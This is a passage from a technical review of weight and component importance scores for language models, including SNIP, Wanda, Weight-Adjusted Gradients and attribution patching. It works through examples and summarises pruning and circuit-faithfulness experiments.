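where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The SNIP score is the absolute value of this derivative, $|w_j\,\partial L/\partial w_j|$. Lee and colleagues also divide by the sum of all the scores, which doesn't affect the ranking, and keep the top-scoring weights of the whole network.

SNIP takes the absolute value of a connection's influence on the loss because the network still has to learn, and training can use a connection with a strong influence in either direction. This reason doesn't apply to locating a fact in a trained model, because no further training will follow. The absolute value also hides whether deleting the weight would raise or lower the loss.

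Another problem is that SNIP was designed for untrained models. The closer a model is to a minimum of the loss, the smaller the first-order term is, and the more of a weight's true effect comes from the curvature that SNIP ignores. Language models are rarely at an exact minimum for a particular calibration set, especially a narrow one, so the scores are still somewhat informative.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, show how researchers adapt SNIP to trained models. Each calibration example $x$ is a prompt with a desired response, and its loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt. The score of a weight is the average over examples of

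$$\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The score is meant to measure a weight's importance for safety when the examples are harmful requests with refusals, and for general usefulness when they are ordinary requests with helpful answers.

### Wanda

Wanda stands for "weights and activations". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* as a quick way to prune models that are too large to retrain. It needs neither gradients nor a Hessian.

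Take a weight matrix $W$ whose row $i$ produces output $i$. For token $t$, with inputs $x_{tj}$, that output is $\sum_jW_{ij}x_{tj}$. Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes this one output by $W_{ij}x_{tj}$ and leaves the layer's other outputs alone. The total squared error over the calibration tokens is therefore

$$\sum_t(W_{ij}x_{tj})^2=W_{ij}^2\sum_tx_{tj}^2=\big(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2\big)^2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$, the norm of input $j$, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The Wanda score is the square root of this error:

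$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

*QK-Wanda* (2026) points out that the squared score is exactly the squared error in the layer's output from deleting one weight. When several weights are deleted from the same row, the scores are only a guide to the total error, because they ignore how errors from correlated inputs can add up or cancel.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that uses the error in a layer's output instead of the training loss. The assumptions that were approximate in 1989 hold exactly for this error when a single weight is deleted. The error is zero before the deletion, so there is no first-order term, and it is exactly quadratic in the weight. It is still uncertain whether an error in this output affects anything the model does afterwards.

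The input norm matters a lot in large language models because a few of the values passed between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these values can contribute more than a large weight on an ordinary input, but ranking by size alone would delete the small weight first.

Wanda's original procedure estimates the input norms from 128 sequences of web text. It prunes the layers in order and recomputes the inputs after each one, so the scores in a late layer depend partly on which weights were removed from earlier layers.

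### Why the comparison stays within a row

Sun, Liu and colleagues compare each weight only with the others in its row, and delete the same share of every row. They chose this grouping because it consistently worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, even when they ranked weights by size alone. They found no such advantage in image classifiers and suggest that it may be specific to language models.

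Another reason to compare Wanda scores only within a row is that scores in different rows measure errors in different outputs, and the formula doesn't account for how much each output matters. An error of 1 could be disastrous in one output and harmless in another. Within a row, all the errors fall on the same output, so its importance doesn't affect the ranking. *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) derives a variant that multiplies $|W|$ by an output-side factor instead of the input norm. That factor is the same for the whole row, so within a row the variant ranks weights by $|W|$ alone.

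If the procedure selects the top 5% of the weights in each row, it takes 5% from every layer, wherever the behaviour is located. Wanda scores can then suggest which inputs matter to a given output, but they can't show that a behaviour depends on one layer more than another.

### How a behaviour enters the scores

Wanda uses no loss, so it has no target output. On the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", the Wanda scores are the same whether the experimenter is looking for "Dublin" or "Cork". SNIP scores would differ, because the loss depends on the answer.

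A behaviour can affect Wanda scores only through the calibration inputs. Li and colleagues calculate the input norms over the response tokens alone, so on a set of refusals the norms measure the layer's inputs while the model is reading or producing a refusal.

The choice of data can change Wanda's ranking only in a limited way. Switching from general text to refusals multiplies the scores of all the weights on input $j$ by the same factor, the ratio of that input's norms on the two datasets. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million Wanda scores, but the data affect them only through the 4,096 input norms. Wanda can therefore pick out an input that is unusually active during refusals, but it can't distinguish the weights that use this input to produce a refusal from those that use it for something else, except by their size.

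For a single token, SNIP and Wanda rank the weights in a row of $W$ in the same order. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $x_j\,\partial L/\partial y_i$, where $y_i$ is output $i$, so the SNIP score is the Wanda score times $|\partial L/\partial y_i|$, which is the same for every weight in the row. Over many tokens the orders can differ, because SNIP counts a token more when the loss is more sensitive to that output. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the selections of SNIP, Wanda and a third method overlapped by more than 0.6 in a safety-trained model, with each method apparently selecting 30% of the weights. Random selections would overlap by about 0.3, but SNIP and Wanda should agree to some extent because their scores are related, so the higher overlap is not independent confirmation that the selected weights are the right ones.

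### An example with three weights

As an example, suppose a single output has weights $(2,-0.5,0.1)$ and inputs $(0.1,1,10)$. The weights contribute 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0, so the output $y$ is 0.7. The loss is $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ for a target $t$. The table compares the scores with the actual change in loss from deleting each weight.

| Weight | Input | Wanda | SNIP, t = 1.2 | True change, t = 1.2 | SNIP, t = 0.7 | True change, t = 0.7 |
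|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.02 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |

With a target of 1.2, the output is too low by 0.5. The loss is 0.125, its derivative with respect to the output is −0.5, and every SNIP score is half the corresponding Wanda score. Both methods correctly rank the weight 0.1 first, although it is the smallest of the three in magnitude. Both rank the weight −0.5 second, even though removing it would raise the output to exactly 1.2 and reduce the loss to zero. The ranking therefore can't be read as a list of weights that support the right answer.

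When the target is 0.7, the output already matches it, so the gradient and all the SNIP scores are zero, even though deleting any of the weights would increase the loss. Wanda ranks the weights correctly here because it measures distance from the current output, which is the right one. Deleting a weight increases the loss by exactly half the square of its Wanda score, which is also the value Optimal Brain Damage would give.

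A ranking of single weights can't show how the effects of deleting several weights combine. For example, with the target at 0.7, deleting both of the weights 2 and −0.5 raises the loss by 0.045, which is less than deleting −0.5 alone does, because their contributions have opposite signs and the errors partly cancel.

Integrating the gradient as each weight shrinks to zero would fix the zero scores, and for the weight 0.1 it gives the true change of 0.5. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to prune image classifiers. It shrank each neuron's weights in steps and found that some neurons' gradients rose sharply along the way, so a low gradient at the start was misleading. However, it added up the sizes of the gradients and ignored their signs, so the total does not estimate the change in loss.

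### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Keeping the sign of the SNIP product would have revealed the problem with −0.5. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, define the score of a parameter $\theta_i$ as

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i=-\theta_i\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This is the first term of the Taylor expansion for deleting the parameter, so a positive score predicts that deletion will raise the loss and a negative one that it will lower it. In the example with $t=1.2$, the scores are 0.1, −0.25 and 0.5, and all three signs are right. The absolute value of the score on one example is the SNIP score before normalisation. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the same product appears in earlier pruning work, where it served as an approximation and was not studied for its own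 sake.

They interpret the score as sensitivity to relative changes. If each parameter changes from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i(1+\epsilon_i)$, for small $\epsilon_i$, then

$$\ell(\theta')-\ell(\theta)=-\sum_i\epsilon_i\,\mathrm{WAG}_i+O(\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2)$$

Enlarging the weight 0.1 by 1% should therefore change the loss by about −0.005, and this estimate is within 0.00005 of the actual change. The score equals the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $\log|\theta_i|$, because equal steps in $\log|\theta_i|$ are equal percentage changes in the weight. An ordinary gradient instead measures sensitivity to adding the same small amount to each weight, whatever its size.

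The relative measure has the practical advantage of being unaffected by rescaling that doesn't change what the network computes. If one doubles a weight and halves its input, the weight's size doubles and its gradient halves, so a ranking by either can change, but their product stays the same, as do Wanda scores.

Datta and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed total size of relative changes $\lVert\epsilon\rVert=r$, the largest first-order rise in loss is $r\lVert\mathrm{WAG}\rVert$, which occurs when each $\epsilon_i$ is proportional to $-\mathrm{WAG}_i$. They conclude that trained models are "scale-balanced" systems, in which the highest-scoring parameters are the most fragile, and that this helps explain why masking (zeroing) these parameters makes a model collapse.

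The theorem is correct but doesn't establish that claim. It would hold for any smooth loss, including that of an untrained network, so it provides no evidence about what training does. It also covers only small changes, and deleting a weight changes it by 100%. For the weight 0.1, the linear prediction is a rise in loss of 0.5, half the true rise. The predicted sign is also unreliable for such a large change. In the masking experiments, even the parameters with the most negative scores, whose removal was predicted to lower the loss, were critical.

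### Choices that change the ranking

Two studies that both use "SNIP" can rank the same weights differently, for example because one averages the signed products of weight and gradient before taking absolute values and the other averages afterwards. Suppose the calibration set for the three weights contains the same inputs twice, once with a target of 1.2 and once with 0.2. The signed products for the two targets are equal and opposite, so averaging them first gives every weight a score of 0. Taking absolute values first gives scores of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5.

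Averaging before taking absolute values correctly estimates the first-order change in loss over the whole set, but in a well-trained model that change may be close to zero for most weights. Taking absolute values first preserves the scores of weights that matter a great deal to individual examples, whether they raise or lower the loss. It may also recover some of the missing curvature, because for log-probability losses the average *squared* gradient approximates the diagonal of the Hessian when the model fits the data well. But it scores a weight that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half as highly as one that always helps. Papers are not always clear about which order they use. Yi and colleagues write that they take absolute values for each example before averaging, but their formula for the average omits the absolute value signs.

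The weights selected also depend on which scores are compared with each other. If one row has scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5 and another has 4, 3, 2 and 1, selecting the top half of all eight takes the entire first row. Selecting the top half of each row takes 8, 7, 4 and 3. A global comparison makes sense for SNIP because all its scores estimate changes in the same loss. However, it allows the selection to concentrate in a few places, which makes a layer-matched random control more important.

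Researchers often combine the scores of single weights into a score for a row, a neuron or a layer. With $t=1.2$, the signed scores of the three weights add up to 0.35, and their absolute values add up to 0.85. Deleting the whole row raises the loss by about 0.6. The signed sum is the proper first-order estimate, but positive and negative scores can largely cancel. Datta and colleagues found that the average signed score was close to zero in every layer of the models they examined. Summing absolute values avoids this cancellation but counts opposing weights as if they reinforced each other. Yvinec and colleagues instead multiply the norm of a neuron's weights by the norm of its gradient. Applied to the loss in this example, that would give about 10.4, because it combines the large weight 2 with the large gradient of a different weight.

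Sums also favour units with more weights, and averages can hide a few weights with exceptional scores. In the models Datta and colleagues studied, the 0.0002% of weights with the most extreme scores were mostly in the final layer, but the average absolute score was highest in the early and middle layers. Which layer appears to matter most therefore depends on whether one looks at the extreme scores or the average.

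Whether a row corresponds to one neuron depends on the matrix. In the matrix that feeds an MLP layer's neurons, each row holds one neuron's input weights. In the matrix that carries their output back to the residual stream, each column is one neuron's value vector, and each row contains a weight from every neuron in the layer. Adding the signed products $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ down a column of this second matrix gives the neuron's activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over all tokens. Integrated gradients would give the same result if it used the loss as the target output, a baseline of zero, and only the last point of its path.

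## Do the scores predict the damage done by removing parameters?

SNIP and Wanda were designed for pruning, which remains a common test of such scores. If a network still works well without its lowest-scoring weights, those weights were dispensable as a group. But a score can pass this test even if it carries little information about which weights matter, because large networks have many weights to spare. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found that two image classifiers could still be trained to full accuracy after a random 20% of their initial weights were removed.

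Successful pruning also shows little about how well a score ranks the weights that remain. A score might identify the useless half of a network's weights but rank the useful half in random order. Such a score would work for pruning but not for localisation, which relies on the top of the ranking.

### What SNIP and Wanda achieved

SNIP can remove most of an image classifier's weights before training with almost no loss of accuracy. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) used it to prune 90% of the weights in VGG19, which then classified 93.65% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, compared with 93.70% for the full network. But SNIP does worse than training the network first and then deleting its smallest weights. On the related VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues could remove 59% of the weights with SNIP before accuracy fell, compared with 93.1% when they deleted the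 smallest weights after training.

Wanda prunes trained models, usually without retraining them, so the result depends more directly on the ranking. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares Wanda with pruning by weight size ("magnitude") on two LLaMA-2 models. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better, and the intact 7B model scores 5.47.

| Weights removed | 7B, magnitude | 7B, Wanda | 13B, magnitude | 13B, Wanda |
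|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.00 | 6.92 | 6.82 | 5.97 |
| 60% | 1,920 | 10.79 | 11.82 | 8.39 |
| 70% | 50,000 | 77.08 | 218.1 | 45.19 |
| 80% | 110,000 | 2,226 | 39,000 | 1,127 |

Wanda's advantage is large, but by the time 80% of the weights are removed, both methods have destroyed both models. The advantage also appears in newer models. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that removing half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B gave a perplexity of 568.93 with magnitude and 7.67 with Wanda. For the 72B model, the perplexities were 444.81 and 3.70.

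Those figures are for models that had not been repaired. The same experiments also included reconstruction, which adjusts the surviving weights so that parts of the network again produce roughly their original outputs. With the most effective version, perplexity at 7B was 7.94 for magnitude and 7.40 for Wanda. Reconstruction removed nearly all of the difference in perplexity between a bad ranking and a good one, so the quality of a repaired model is poor evidence about the score used to prune it.

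Even without repair, it is hard to say how much of Wanda's advantage comes from its score. Wanda removes the same share of weights from every row, so it can't gain by removing fewer from the layers that matter most. But Sun, Liu and colleagues found that comparing weights within rows also improves magnitude pruning, so some of the gain may come from the grouping. Magnitude pruning also can't serve as a random baseline, because an experiment described below found that ranking weights by magnitude can do worse than ranking them at random.

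Wanda's score measures error in a layer's output, but reducing that error does not necessarily reduce the damage to the model. *QK-Wanda* tests a variant that scores an attention layer's query and key matrices jointly, since the layer uses their outputs together. When 80% of the weights in these matrices were removed, the variant gave a lower error than Wanda in the combined result on three of four Llama 3 models, but a higher perplexity on all four.

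### Shuffling the pruned weights

In 2020, two groups independently tested whether SNIP's success depended on which weights it chose. As a layer-matched random control, they shuffled the positions of the removed weights within each layer, then trained the network as usual. If accuracy stays the same after shuffling, the scores helped only by setting how many weights to remove from each layer.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su and colleagues found that shuffling did not reduce accuracy on VGG19 or ResNet32. Frankle and colleagues found that it preserved or improved accuracy for SNIP and three other methods, including on a large network trained on ImageNet.

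Su and colleagues then computed the scores on images with random labels and scrambled pixels, and trained the pruned networks on the real images. The networks pruned with SNIP performed just as well as when the scores came from uncorrupted data, so SNIP's choice of parameters can't have depended much on what the network was supposed to learn.

Finally, Su and colleagues chose which weights to keep at random instead of by score, and set each layer's share with a simple formula that keeps fewer weights in deeper layers. With 90% of VGG19 removed, the network reached 93.77% accuracy, slightly more than SNIP's 93.65%. With 98% removed, it reached 92.45%, while SNIP averaged 81.37% and varied widely between runs, because it can leave some layers with almost no weights. But they had based their formula on the shares that SNIP and similar methods produced, so those shares did contain useful information.

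These results do not carry over directly to a trained language model. Before training, the weights in a layer are random, and the network has not yet stored anything in them. Frankle and colleagues found that SNIP became sensitive to shuffling when they applied it after some training. Pruning a fully trained network by weight size is also sensitive to shuffling. Su and colleagues removed 90% of the weights in a trained ResNet32 this way, then trained it further and reached 94.14% accuracy. Accuracy was 92.38% when they shuffled the values of the surviving weights within each layer before the further training.

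Another method may also find good individual weights at the start of training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search that gives each weight a probability of being kept, and its choices beat shuffled versions of themselves. According to the paper, though, the share of weights in each layer is the only thing that scores like SNIP optimise well.

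### Removing rows from language models

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) measured how much removing weight rows damaged the general language ability of trained language models, before turning to refusals. They scored whole rows, ranked the rows of all attention and MLP layers together, and set either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked ones to zero, without retraining or repair. If a ranking is right, removing its lowest rows should do little harm and removing its highest rows should do a lot.

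They compared seven ways of ranking:

- **Random** order, averaged over three draws.
- **Magnitude**, the average absolute weight in the row.
- **Wanda**, summed over the row.
- **Mean activation**, the average absolute output of the row.
- **Integrated gradients**, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, which starts at the model's output and divides the credit for it among the contributing units, one layer at a time.
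- **Consensus**, the average of a row's ranks under integrated gradients and LRP.

They computed the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia articles, then measured perplexity on 256 other passages and average accuracy on eight standard tasks. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has about 1.38 million rows. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an accuracy of 0.671. The last column is the rank correlation between scores computed on eight passages and on all 128.

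| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Accuracy, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 0.316 | 645,432 | – |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 0.308 | 2,030,000 | – |
| Wanda, summed | 360,083 | 0.285 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 0.299 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 0.292 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 0.383 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
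| Consensus | 66.1 | 0.392 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

Integrated gradients found rows that matter less than average, but removing them still did serious damage. Perplexity rose ninefold, and accuracy ended much closer to a ruined model's roughly 0.28 than to the original 0.671. With only 10% of the rows removed, accuracy was 0.584 when integrated gradients chose the rows and 0.313 when they were chosen at random.

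The differences between the largest perplexities in the table mean little. LLaMA-3.1-8B chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. A model with a perplexity of 360,000 or 760,000 does worse than that and is ruined either way. Removing even a random 30% of the parameters ruins the model, so removing the highest-ranked 30% can't distinguish the methods.

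Removing 5% is more informative. When Eswar and colleagues removed the 5% ranked highest by integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 653,000, but it rose only to 13.3 when they removed the lowest 5%. With summed Wanda and magnitude, removing the lowest-ranked 5% did more damage than removing the highest. Perplexity reached 77,800 for the lowest and 38,100 for the highest under summed Wanda, and 91,800 and 21,800 under magnitude. The random baseline varied widely at this level, with averages of 101 and 5,647 for two sets of three draws that differed only by chance. Even so, removing the lowest-ranked rows by magnitude did far more damage than either set.

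The other models show a similar pattern when the lowest 30% of rows are gone:

| Model | Intact | Random | Wanda, summed | LRP | Integrated gradients | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 548,318 | 359,248 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 101,662 | 347,227 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 7,190,000 | 19,500,000 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 3.2 billion | 907,000 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

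### Choosing layers or choosing rows

Most of the rows that integrated gradients and LRP score as important are in the early and middle layers, while magnitude and Wanda tend to give high scores to rows in late layers. Eswar and colleagues therefore also ran a layer-matched random control for integrated gradients and another for LRP.

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the layer-matched control for integrated gradients had a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 762,286 for a uniform random choice and 97.8 for integrated gradients itself. The corresponding losses, which are the logarithms of these perplexities, were 7.2, 13.5 and 4.6. Measured by loss, about 70% of the method's advantage over the uniform choice came from how many rows it took from each layer, and the rest came from which rows it took. On Qwen3-8B, the number of rows per layer accounted for about three quarters of the advantage.

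Removing the rows that LRP ranked lowest did more damage than removing random rows from the same layers. Perplexity was 830 rather than 459 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 724 rather than 649 on Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus ranking, which gave a perplexity of 66.1, and conclude that the choice of layers does not explain the consensus ranking's success. That is correct, and it is also true of integrated gradients. But at the lower end of LRP's ranking, its whole advantage over uniform chance seems to come from its choice of layers.

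### A stable ranking can be wrong

Wanda's ranking of the rows barely changed between eight passages and 128, yet it was among the worst at predicting which rows could be removed with little damage. Stability measures only how much a ranking depends on the sample of text. Ranking the rows alphabetically by name would be perfectly stable, as is ranking them by magnitude, because neither uses any text.

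Wanda needs only a few passages to estimate its input norms. More text makes the estimates more precise, but the norms may not show which parameters matter. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda's ranking had a correlation of −0.58 with that of integrated gradients, so Wanda consistently tended to rank low the parameters that integrated gradients ranked high.

Integrated gradients depends more on the sample, because a row's effect on the loss varies from text to text. When Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on general web text instead of Wikipedia, perplexity after removing the lowest-scoring 30% was 205.5 rather than 97.8. This is a weakness, but the ranking was still far better than any of the stable ones.

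### Why this is not a test of Wanda pruning

The poor results for Wanda come from a score that Eswar and colleagues derived from it, not from Wanda as Sun, Liu and colleagues designed it, which compares weights only within a row. Eswar and colleagues needed a score for whole rows, so they used

$$s_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$$

where $\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$ is the root mean square of input $j$. They then compared rows from different matrices and layers, although Wanda scores take no account of how much each output matters.

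The sum also tends to be larger for longer rows. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, each row of the matrices that carry MLP outputs to the residual stream has 14,336 weights, while rows in all other matrices have 4,096.

Deleting whole rows is also harsher than deleting scattered weights, so the row experiment doesn't contradict Wanda's success in ordinary pruning. But the experiment does show that adding up Wanda scores is a poor way to decide which rows or layers matter.

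On Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest summed Wanda scores left perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 0.692, both unchanged. Mean activation gave exactly the same figures. Perhaps these rows belong to the part of Gemma that processes images and receive no input from text, in which case any score based on activity would rank them low. Removing 15% of rows by Wanda score raised perplexity to about 15,000. Integrated gradients did worse than random selection, as removing its lowest 5% of rows raised perplexity to 45.1, compared with 34.5 for random rows.

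### A few critical weights

Datta and colleagues tested the very top of a ranking. They fine-tuned three models on coding, mathematics and common-sense questions, and scored every weight in the attention and MLP layers by the signed product of its value and its gradient. They then zeroed a few thousand weights at a time, choosing those with the highest scores, the lowest scores or the largest absolute scores. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone.

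In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance on most of the tasks close to zero. Zeroing the comparison sets of weights did not consistently cause a collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to divide 20 dollars among a boy named Greg and his three siblings. When Datta and colleagues zeroed the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute scores, the model repeated Greg's name endlessly. When they zeroed the 8,000 lowest-scoring weights instead, it wrote a fluent answer but left Greg out of the count. It solved the problem correctly whenever they selected the weights to zero by weight value alone or gradient alone.

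This is strong evidence that the product finds weights with a very large effect, and does so more reliably than either factor alone. It is weaker evidence that the score picks out the right weights within a layer, because the selected weights were mostly in the last layers. A better control would use random weights of similar size from the same layers. Datta and colleagues also computed the scores on each task's evaluation set, but that is unlikely to explain such a complete collapse.

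The experiment also doesn't test the rest of the ranking. A score that put those 1,500 weights first and the other three billion in random order would produce the same collapse. Zeroing the weights with the "lowest" scores doesn't test it either, because those scores are the most negative and are also large in magnitude. Pruning would remove the weights with scores near zero, and the experiment doesn't zero those.

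The reverse can also happen, with a ranking that is almost entirely right and still disastrous to use. Suppose that a score orders three billion weights perfectly, except that it puts the 1,500 most critical ones at the bottom. Each of these is out of place by about $n$ ranks, where $n$ is the number of weights, so Spearman's correlation with the true order is about

$$1-\frac{6\times1500\times n^2}{n^3}=1-\frac{9000}{n}\approx0.999997$$

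Anyone who pruned the lowest 1% would destroy the model.

Another experiment by Datta and colleagues tests a larger part of the ranking, but with milder damage. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. They reduced most weights from 16 bits to 4, but in each matrix they kept the 5% or 10% of weight groups with the highest average absolute scores at full precision. Every matrix kept the same share, so ranking some layers above others gave no advantage.

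On LLaMA3.2-3B, the quantised model solved 35.2% of coding problems on average with protected groups chosen using the score, compared with 29.2% with random groups and 29.7% with groups chosen by size. Optimal Brain Surgeon's criterion did about as well as the score, at 34.8%. On Gemma3-12B, the model solved 53.3% with the score and 52.3% with random groups, a difference smaller than the uncertainty from three runs.

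## Do gradient scores agree with direct interventions on a model's components?

Pruning tests evaluate a ranking by the combined damage from many deletions. Interpretability researchers often want to know how much one component matters to one task, and they can check a component's score against its measured effect. They are usually trying to find a circuit, the set of connected components that carries out the task. In a much-studied example, the model has to complete "After Ann and Tom reached the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ann". A researcher can patch every attention head and MLP layer in turn and keep those with large effects, or estimate the same effects from gradients with a fraction of the compute.

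### Attribution patching

The usual shortcut is attribution patching. Nanda proposed it, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested it systematically. It needs two prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is" and "The capital of France is", and a target output $L$, such as the log-probability of "Dublin".

1. Run the model on the France prompt and save each component's activation $a'$.
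2. Run it on the Ireland prompt and save each activation $a$.
3. Run one backward pass from $L$ on the Ireland prompt, which gives the gradient of $L$ with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between the activations by the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The result estimates how much $L$ would change if the experimenter patched $a'$ into the Ireland run. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the Ireland prompt and 1 on the France prompt, and $L$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.4. When $a'=0$, the formula has the same form as Weight-Adjusted Gradients, but uses activations instead of weights.

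Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each component. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár and colleagues, who count each neuron once per token. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

### Components that the estimate misses

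Exact patching of the top-ranked components will identify those whose scores are too high, but a component whose score is too low may never be shortlisted for that check. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on these false negatives and found two common causes.

One cause is saturated attention. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes hardly affect the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. If only one key (the vector that a head matches against its query) changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid function of the match score. At a score of 5, the weight is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066. If the patch lowers the score to 0, the linear estimate of the change in weight is −0.03, but the weight falls by 0.49.

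The other cause is cancellation, because a component can raise $L$ directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. For keys and queries, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellations, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

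In Pythia-12B, many of the attention components that plain attribution patching missed were keys and queries, and recomputing the attention weights recovered most of them. Blocking gradients mainly recovered a few MLP neurons, and it helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to be specific to one prompt. Even plain attribution patching found the most important components in fewer model runs than methods that patch random or fixed groups. AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect missed.

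### Scoring connections

A circuit also has edges, the connections between components. Because a component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, an experimenter can change what component $u$ contributes to component $v$ without changing what it contributes to any other. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effect as

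$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and altered prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$.

Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching (EAP) against three circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of the three tasks, EAP separated the circuit's edges from the others better than ACDC, a slower method that patches edges directly. But EAP's scores estimated the effects of patching poorly. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects, a correlation of about 0.52.

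The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. This low slope reflects scatter more than consistent exaggeration, although Syed and colleagues conclude from it that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of such a line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation was close to the slope, so the estimates and the true effects must have had almost the same spread.

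EAP fails completely if $L$ measures how far the patched model's output is from its normal output. That distance is at its minimum in the normal run, so every gradient is zero, just as every SNIP score is zero when the output already matches the target. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $e$ and $e'$, and averages the gradients:

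$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e'+\frac{k}{m}(e-e')}$$

The experiments used $m=5$, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP. An edge's score may differ from the effect of patching that edge, as can also happen when a whole layer is scaled at once.

Hanna and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) with the exact effects of patching all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. Its Pearson correlation with the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG did worse on Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of edge pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The two measures can disagree because a few edges with extreme effects can dominate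 a Pearson correlation, while a rank correlation mostly reflects the many edges that hardly matter. EAP-IG shared more top-ranked edges with exact patching than EAP did, but only within about the top 50.

Those few edges can decide whether a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations on all edges outside it with those from the altered prompt. A circuit that scores $m$ has a faithfulness of $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on the normal and altered prompts. On the task of naming a given capital's country, EAP-IG's circuits in GPT-2 were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. On the name task from the introduction,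 both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

Using hand-made circuits as the right answers also has a weakness, because a circuit can include the right components but lack the connections between them. For the name task, the smallest EAP circuit that included 90% of the known circuit's components had a faithfulness of zero.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

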